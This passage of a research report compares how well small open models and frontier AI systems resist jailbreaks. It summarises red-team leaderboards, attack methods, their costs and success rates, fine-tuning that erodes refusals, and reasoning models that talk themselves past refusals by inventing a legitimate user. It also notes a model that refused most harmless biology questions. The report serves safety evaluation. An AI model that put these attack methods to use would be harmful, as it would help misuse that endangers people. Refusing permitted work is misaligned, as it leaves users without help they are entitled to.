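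In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. For 45 open models, they used a statistical model to estimate the separate effects of release date and size on the share of unethical responses. That share was 13 percentage points lower for models released one standard deviation later, holding size constant, and 10.5 points lower for models one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale), holding release date constant.

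This supports the view that newer open models are safer, and not only because they are larger, at least on plain commands. However, the equation cannot fully separate the effect of release date from that of developer. The Llama models tested (3, 3.1 and 3.2) all date from 2024, while the Gemma models date from 2025 and 2026, so the later models mostly come from other companies. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no difference between model families after accounting for size and date, but they had only four families and call the result suggestive. Within Qwen, newer models were not consistently safer.

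### How new training weakens old refusals

Developers often try to improve a small model by training it further on mathematics, code or a larger model's answers. These examples are harmless, but they almost never show a refusal, and training on them changes the same weights that earlier safety training adjusted. The model can become more likely to comply with any prompt, including those it should refuse.

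Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this on three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They used about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. In one version of the experiment, they simply fine-tuned the small model on the answers. In the other they used distillation, in which the small model also learns to match the probabilities that a larger model from the same family gives to each possible next token. The distillation procedure minimises

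loss = ½ × (error on the written answers) + ½ × (difference from the larger model's probabilities)

The table gives ASRs on two collections of harmful requests, for training in the models' usual chat format.

| Model | Requests | Original | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
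| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Every model became less safe. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, plain fine-tuning reduced safety as much as distillation did, so the larger model's influence cannot be the main cause in those cases. On HarmBench, distillation made Llama and Gemma clearly less safe than fine-tuning did.

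Formatting also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, distilled Qwen's HarmBench rate stayed at 17.8 per cent and Gemma's rose only to 14.3 per cent, but Llama's reached 29.8 per cent. The models also gained less from training in this safer format.

### Models that reason their way past a refusal

Reasoning training can have a much larger effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had received extra training in mathematics, code or science, including Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The original models had an ASR below 5 per cent on StrongREJECT's plain requests, while the reasoning versions ranged from 60 to 95 per cent. The threshold for success was only 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, so some of these answers may have been only slightly harmful. The same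 threshold applied to the original models, so it cannot explain the increase.

The models' reasoning showed how some refusals failed. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, a model might assume that the user was a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested it. Between 20 and 60 per cent of the harmful answers followed reasoning of this kind. In more than 85 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal. The models could still recognise harm, even though they no longer acted on it. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, they classified 95 to 99 per cent correctly.

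Yong and Bach looked for an explanation in the internal activations of s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made by training Qwen2.5 7B on only 1,000 examples. The activations associated with complying were much stronger than in Qwen2.5 7B. As s1.1-7B generated reasons to answer a request, the activations associated with seeing the request as harmful weakened. Restoring those activations during the reasoning brought back some refusals.

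DeepSeek's R1 models are the best-known small models distilled from a reasoning model. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 29.7 per cent of OR-Bench's harmful requests, compared with 0.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 15.7 and 0.0 per cent. Part of this gap may come from refusals that the models never learned, rather than refusals they lost. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek started some of its distilled models, including the 32-billion-parameter one, from Qwen base models without instruction training. Budathoki and colleagues started from models that already refused, as did Yong and Bach for s1.1-7B, so their results are better evidence of lost refusals.

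Other tests of the R1 models mostly show that they are less safe, though not on every measure. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that the 70-billion-parameter version was less safe than Llama 3.3 70B on all four of their benchmarks. Results in Chinese were mixed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared six distilled models with the instruction-trained models they took as the originals. The distilled models refused slightly less often in four of the six cases, but the share of harmful answers also fell in four. The largest fall, from 15.8 to 7.1 per cent, was in the smallest model, so distillation can evidently add some safety to a model that had little.

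A model trained to copy another model's reasoning may also learn the form of that reasoning without learning to use it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determined whether DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B would refuse. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause of the difference.

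Training a small model on a larger model's safe answers does not always make it safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful ones. The reasoning behind the safe answers often failed to identify the harm, or included dangerous details before the refusal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found a similar result in models trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded on o1-mini itself only 3.1 per cent of the time, and the paper argues that distillation magnified this small weakness in those models.

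Well-chosen examples work much better. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of s1.1-7B, and the resulting model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability. STAR1 and RealSafe, the two robust 1.5-billion-parameter models in the study of 59 small models, also learned from such examples. A developer can therefore prevent much of the damage by adding a few examples, but has to test for it first. Many people who fine-tune open models and publish the results have no safety team to run those tests.

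### Progress depends on the developer

Newer small models are harder to jailbreak in some families but not all, and the improvement has not been steady. Qwen and Mistral made clear gains in 2025, while Gemma got worse before it improved. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's frontier models also did not become more robust with every version.

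A model's developer can matter more than its release date. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and Huawei's openPangu 7B, all released between July and September 2025, were less safe than Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024. Li and colleagues work for Huawei, so they had no obvious reason to understate openPangu's safety. *LJ-Bench* (2026), which tested jailbreaks on requests related to US crimes, also found large differences between developers. Llama 3.1 8B and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters resisted best, while Mistral 7B and a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters were easy to jailbreak.

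These differences can persist as models improve. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared larger models that accept both text and images, and found the same order of resistance in two successive generations. Anthropic's model was the most resistant and Mistral's the least, with OpenAI's and Alibaba's in between.

However, a developer's good record on one kind of test does not guarantee that its models will be safe on another. Llama models answered almost no harmful requests in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, but were the least safe family in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital simulation, with an average violation rate of 80.7 per cent. In that simulation, Llama 3.2 3B refused 57 per cent of harmless commands and still had a violation rate above 60 per cent on harmful ones. Its refusals, learned mostly from conversations, did not reliably predict what it would do when its answers controlled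 a robot.

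## How frontier systems of the same date hold up

Frontier systems differ from one another almost as widely as small open models do. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for two frontier systems and hundreds for two others. A frontier system's resistance can come from the model's own refusals or from safeguards around the model, but a downloaded model comes with only its refusals. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists five safeguard practices, of which only pre-training data filtering and post-training change the model itself.

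### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four flagship systems through their developers' APIs: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They looked for universal jailbreaks in five threat domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one domain.

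The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role play, false authority and encodings, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the test had three stages:

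1. Each attack ran on eight requests per domain and went forward if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The remaining attacks ran on 24 new requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that passed ran on all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 54.

Half of the requests are for technical details with little innocent use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, wrote many of the requests.

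| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Gemini, 1.8 per cent of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46 per cent of the expert's. On Grok, the figures were 6.3 and 77 per cent. The expert mostly exploited the same weak domains that the random attacks had exposed.

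A random search of 1,000 attacks found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol, but many could remain undiscovered. If a share *q* of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent only when *q* exceeds about 0.3 per cent. Since there are over 100 million possible attacks, roughly 300,000 could be universal without contradicting the random search. That many is unlikely, however, because all 500 expert-built attacks also failed.

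The 75 per cent threshold is also stricter than it looks, because the judge misses some harmful answers. On 600 answers that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones. If it made these errors evenly, an attack with a true success rate *a* would reach the threshold when

0.764 × *a* + 0.023 × (1 − *a*) = 0.75

which gives *a* = 98 per cent. For biology, where the judge missed a third of the harmful answers, even an attack that always worked would usually fall short. The errors can't be that even, since ten biology jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. But the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The judge is less likely to have hidden many successes against the two stronger developers. When people reviewed 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful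 jailbreaks.

### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. They divide what the team spent on a system by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker who wants one jailbreak, and wants to be sure that it is reliable, would spend a different amount. Timm and colleagues estimate it as

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

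The cost estimate assumes that the attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first that passes. The estimate is higher if the working jailbreaks are close variants of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. Outside biology, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

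For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI calculates with 95 per cent confidence that finding a universal jailbreak with its method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised that minimum. All of the prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking systems than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. Some attackers would not need the tools, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks take about 15 minutes to find with a search engine.

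### Refusals and filters

Timm and colleagues also sent each request to each system ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. The team recorded how often the API rejected a request before the model generated anything. The table averages the two halves of the request set. An asterisk marks the domains in which random attacks included a universal jailbreak.

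| Subject of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%* | 1%* | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%* | 0%* | 11% | 100% |
| Explosive | 0%* | 0%* | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0%* | 0%* | 88% | 100% |

None of the plain requests reached Fable 5's model, so we can't use them to judge how the model itself refuses. Sol's API let through nearly all of the chemical and explosive requests, and the model itself refused them. Much of Sol's protection in those domains evidently came from the model's training, at least against plain requests.

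Biology is the only domain where all four APIs blocked most plain requests, and the only one where Grok and Gemini withstood the random attacks. This suggests that their biology filters stopped jailbreaks that the models would have answered. Filters are not always enough, however. Grok's API blocked 39 per cent of plain chemical requests, but Grok still had universal jailbreaks in that domain. The blocking rates cover only plain requests, so they cannot show whether the filter or the model stopped a particular jailbreak.

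Testers need the developer's help to separate a model's own refusals more cleanly from the effect of its filters. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with the biology filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused more often in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

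A user of the finished product would never have noticed the early version's weakness, because the filters blocked what the model failed to refuse. If OpenAI had published those weights, anyone who downloaded them would have had a model that rarely refused these requests. A frontier system's record is therefore poor evidence of how its model would behave without filters.

Operators can also repair a system after release. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak three days after its launch on 9 June 2026. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, dealt with the jailbreak and restored access on 1 July. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its clean result applies to the repaired system.

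Strong safeguards can also block harmless requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts over time. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. It had apparently been refusing most of the harmless biology questions before then. Developers who sell to scientists have a reason to loosen such safeguards, so a system may become easier to use and easier to attack without a new version number.

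### Ten minutes and seven hours

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attack frontier systems for much longer than FAR.AI's automated search did. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. They measure robustness by how long an expert takes to find one.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared two unnamed models released six months apart. The older one took about ten minutes to jailbreak, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

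Davies argues that this improvement came mainly from companies' targeted investment and only slightly from models becoming more intelligent. He offers three pieces of evidence:

- In a public competition that AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).
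- One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful requests.
- The latest models from different providers took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours.

The comparison within one model is the most persuasive, because the model's general capability was the same in both tests and so cannot explain why the biology test took 30 times as long. Dedicated classifiers and extra safety training for biology can explain the difference.

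The 40-fold increase is weaker evidence because it rests on only two models, and the ten-minute figure for the older one depended on a public attack still working. If the older model's developer had blocked that attack, the difference might have been much smaller. GPQA is also a rough measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges, and errors in it would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Capability could also matter indirectly, since companies have most reason to protect the models they consider most dangerous.

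If Davies is right, a developer could make a small model much more robust without making it larger. The success of STAR1 and RealSafe also suggests this. But part of the investment he describes went into classifiers outside the model, and he reports much less progress where attackers can change the weights. According to the written summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

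AISI's results do not conflict with FAR.AI's zeros. AISI ran its tests before Fable 5 and Sol came out, and its experts spend hours developing new attacks. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and excluded methods that adapt to a system's replies. Timm and colleagues note that those methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems.

### A newer Claude that is easier to persuade

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers the adaptive attacks missing from the leaderboard. Franco tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories, including many subjects that FAR.AI left out. An open Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters, with its refusals removed, generated the attacks. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models,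 each from a different company, labeled it harmful.

All three Claude models faced two types of attack. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them in response to Claude's replies. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once and gets no feedback.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, both types | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
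| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's overall jailbreak rate was half that of Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, a minor update to Fable 5, did worse than both. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from empty replies. When the models did reply, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The empty replies could have come from the model or from a filter. A filter is plausible because Fable 5's API blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests, but Franco's figures do not separate the two.

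Against persuasion, however, Fable 5.1 remained far weaker than Fable 5 when only actual replies counted. Part of that difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer Qwen model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. He argues that a better attacker should have improved both types of attack by similar amounts, whereas the increase was mostly in persuasion. That argument is not conclusive, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes the first prompt, so a better writer could gain more there than in tree search. Franco treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show whether the attacker explains part of the difference.

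The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the judging rule. If one or two of the five judges are enough to count an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 is the least robust of the three models. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule.

Results by subject fit Davies's argument about targeted investment. In cybersecurity, the ASR was 9.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 but only 0.3 per cent for Fable 5. On misinformation, Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three, at 21.7 per cent. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6 per cent of attacks that sought help with psychological manipulation. A system can be extremely hard to jailbreak for the uses that most worry its developer but fairly easy for others.

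Fixed disguises rarely worked. Franco tried six, including ciphers and well-known role-play templates, in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models. The attempts succeeded 0.17 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. FAR.AI also found that fixed attacks failed against Claude, so a study that relies on old templates can make a frontier system look almost perfect.

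### Systems released in November 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer systems. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of 54 models under the same test, with separate results for chemical and biological weapons.

| System | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

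A difference of a few percentage points per attempt matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, ten attempts at a chemical request would have a 13 per cent chance of at least one success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 44 per cent chance on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect.

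Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models without telling them which ones. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so averages over all participants understate what skilled attackers achieve.

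Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models did worst on the tracker. The comparison covers how models behave as autonomous agents, which includes much more than refusing harmful requests.

### Large open models

Comparing large open models with closed ones helps separate the effect of size from that of openness. If size alone protected models, the largest open models should resist jailbreaks about as well as closed ones.

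Some frontier models do not hold up against jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request sent without a jailbreak, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain. They took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest to prepare was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were also useful.

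Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same contrast. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of plain harmful requests. It gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent when they started each of its answers with the same short text.

Only some commercial services allow this kind of attack, so its success is better evidence of the risks of open weights than of how Kimi's refusals compare with Claude's. The DeepSeek result is easier to compare with the leaderboard because the attack did not depend on access to the model's weights. The team used DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added filters, and the social media jailbreak needed only an ordinary prompt.

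Safeguards can also be weak only on particular subjects. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in an evaluation published by NIST that Kimi K3's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits.

Large open models did better in other tests. The cloud company Ubicloud ran several published benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.8 and three large open models. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
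|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 |

Two of the open models scored almost as high as Claude in Ubicloud's test. But a high score on this test guarantees little, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 and FAR.AI could jailbreak it almost every time. Ubicloud used attacks from JailbreakBench, whose published prompts date from the time of much older models. The close scores may mean only that developers everywhere now defend against those prompts.

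F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) also places some large open models close to closed ones. On its security index for August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01, Nemotron 3 Ultra 94.65 and the largest Qwen3.5 93.18. Two cheaper commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 97.40 and 91.68. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, a closed flagship, entered the leaderboard at the bottom.

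Neither size nor closed weights can explain the whole pattern. Grok 4.5 has closed weights and did worst in both FAR.AI's and F5's tests, while Haiku and Nano, which their developers sell as small, fast models, scored well. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish those two models' parameter counts, and filters may have contributed to their scores. Even so, these scores are a reason not to attribute a small open model's weakness to its size alone.

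### Small open models and frontier systems in one test

Comparing small open models directly with frontier systems of the same date requires running the same jailbreaks on both. Few of the main tests do this, as the table shows.

| Test | Small open models | Closed models | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F5's index (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) | Yes | Four | No |
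| MLCommons v1.0 (2026) | Three | None | Yes |
| Ubicloud | None | One | Yes |
| Timm and colleagues (2026) | None | Seven | Yes |

Only two of the six ran jailbreaks on both, and each has a serious flaw for this purpose.

HarmBench comes closest to comparing small open models with frontier systems of the same date, but its models are from 2023. The most effective attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded less than half as often as the most effective attack on GPT-4 Turbo, even though attackers could use the small model's weights. Frontier systems were therefore not generally more robust at the time. Their developers have since worked on filters and training for more than two years, so the result is a poor guide to how the two groups compare in late 2026.

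F5's index covers current models. In its May 2026 test, the two smallest Qwen3.5 models scored under 2, about 96 points below Fable 5's score in August. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored over 90 in both months, so most of that gap also exists within a single open family. The May and August scores may not be directly comparable, because F5 may have changed its attacks in between. An index score is also not an attack success rate, so a score of 2 does not mean that 98 per cent of attacks worked.

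The study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center tested 27 models, 23 of them open, ranging from 7 billion parameters to large flagships. The researchers worded each request in three ways, with an openly harmful purpose, no stated purpose or a claimed research purpose. They asked each question once, without jailbreaks or retries after a refusal, and describe the resulting rates as lower bounds. The results can be used to compare baseline unsafe rates across this range of sizes, but not resistance to jailbreaks.

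PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time against most of the 59 small models that Wang and colleagues tested. Franco reports a 7.7 per cent success rate for the same attack against Opus 4.8. Much of this roughly eightfold difference could come from how the two studies judged success.

PAIR's success rate against Opus 4.8 was either 8 or 49 per cent, depending on the judge. Franco's panel of five judges confirmed 333 successes in 4,346 attempts. These were only 15.5 per cent of the answers that a single model had first flagged as successful, so the single model must have flagged about 2,150. Wang and colleagues used a third judge on different requests, and nobody has run Franco's panel on the small models' answers.

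## Whether safety lags more than capability

Part of the gap in jailbreak robustness could be a delay. Small open models keep reaching capability scores that frontier systems reached months earlier, and they may also match those systems' robustness, but take longer to do so. In the meantime, people could download a model that is as capable as an earlier frontier system but easier to jailbreak.

### Two lags

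A lag is the time between two dates. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures how far open models trail closed ones with the formula

lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the release date of a model with score *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least *S*. With a capability score, the formula gives the capability lag. With the share of jailbreaks that a model resists, it gives the safety lag, provided that every model faces the same attacks and the same judge.

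The figures in this table are invented to show how the two lags could differ.

| Date | Frontier capability | Small-model capability | Frontier ASR | Small-model ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| July 2024 | 50 | 30 | 40% | 80% |
| January 2025 | 60 | 40 | 30% | 70% |
| July 2025 | 70 | 50 | 20% | 60% |
| January 2026 | 80 | 60 | 10% | 50% |

Frontier models reached a capability score of 40 in January 2024 and small models reached it in January 2025, so the capability lag is 12 months. The frontier models' attack success rate was 50 per cent in January 2024, and small models matched it in January 2026, so the safety lag is 24 months. Throughout 2025, the best small model would be at least as capable as the frontier model of January 2024 but easier to jailbreak.

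If the frontier's score rises steadily, a gap in points converts into time:

lag = gap in points / points gained per year

In the invented example, scores rise by 20 points a year, so a gap of 20 capability points is a lag of one year. Real scores rise less steadily. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, but comparing release dates gave an average of four months. Frontier scores were probably rising faster by then, so the same gain took less time. If scores stop rising, a gap in points can no longer be converted into time.

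The claim that safety lags more than capability depends on three premises:

1. Small models match a frontier system's capability after a delay of known length.
2. They take longer to match its jailbreak robustness.
3. The two delays are measured in ways that allow a comparison.

### The capability lag

Most published estimates of how far open models lag behind frontier models describe the best open models of any size, which are far too large for a personal machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, includes one estimate for models that fit on consumer hardware.

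| Source | Open models | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Large | Cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Large | Cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Any size | General capability, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Any size | General capability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Any size | Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Fit on one gaming card | Four general measures, August 2025 | 6–12 months |

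*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the UK AISI's figures, shows how much a model's lag depends on the test. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been longer than the headline range suggests. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

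Epoch AI counted a model as small if it could run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. Assuming 4-bit compression, it set the limit at 28 billion parameters for one generation of cards and 40 billion for the next. The largest small models in its data have about 33 billion. For each of four measures, it fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the frontier, and defined the lag as the average distance between them. On three of them, the lag was 6.3 months (Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index), 7.3 months (MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test) and 7.4 months (GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions).

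The lag was 12.4 months on the fourth measure, LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This result fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may therefore be longer than most of these figures.

The estimate is from August 2025 and may no longer be accurate, but Epoch has published no newer one for consumer hardware. On LM Arena, small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80. If both trends had continued, the lag would have shrunk by nearly seven months a year. The first premise is therefore roughly true, but the length of the lag in late 2026 is uncertain.

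### An estimate from HELM

Testing the second premise requires robustness scores for small and frontier models from the same test, with dates. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which uses HarmBench's plain requests, comes close to providing these. Two judge models score the answers from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the 81 models with complete results, about a dozen of which are small open models.

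Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) launched the leaderboard with *HELM Safety*, an article that gives HarmBench scores for nine models. They also tested these models on a version of the requests with GCG strings that had been optimised on other models. The table lists the one small open model and the six commercial ones by date.

| Model | Date | Plain requests | With GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|
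| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 0.633 | 0.281 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 0.849 | 0.765 |

On plain requests, Llama 3 8B was at least six weeks behind, because the earlier Claude 3 Haiku scored higher. Under attack, it was not behind any earlier commercial model in the table. Its score under attack was roughly tied with those of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, since with 321 requests, chance could move each score by about 5 points either way.

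The same model was much further behind in capability. In Epoch's data, it scored 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while Claude 2 had scored 49 per cent in July 2023. Its capability lag was therefore at least nine months. For safety to lag more than capability in this case, the safety lag would have to be even longer.

HELM's table includes no commercial model from 2023, so it can't rule out that one was already as safe as Llama 3 8B. Claude 2.1 came out in November 2023, and the most effective attack in the original HarmBench tests succeeded against it only 2.5 per cent of the time. If HELM's judges would have scored it as well as Llama 3 8B, the smaller model's safety lag was at least five months. Its capability lag was at least nine months, but because both figures are minimums, they don't show which lag was longer.

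### What HELM's scores cannot show

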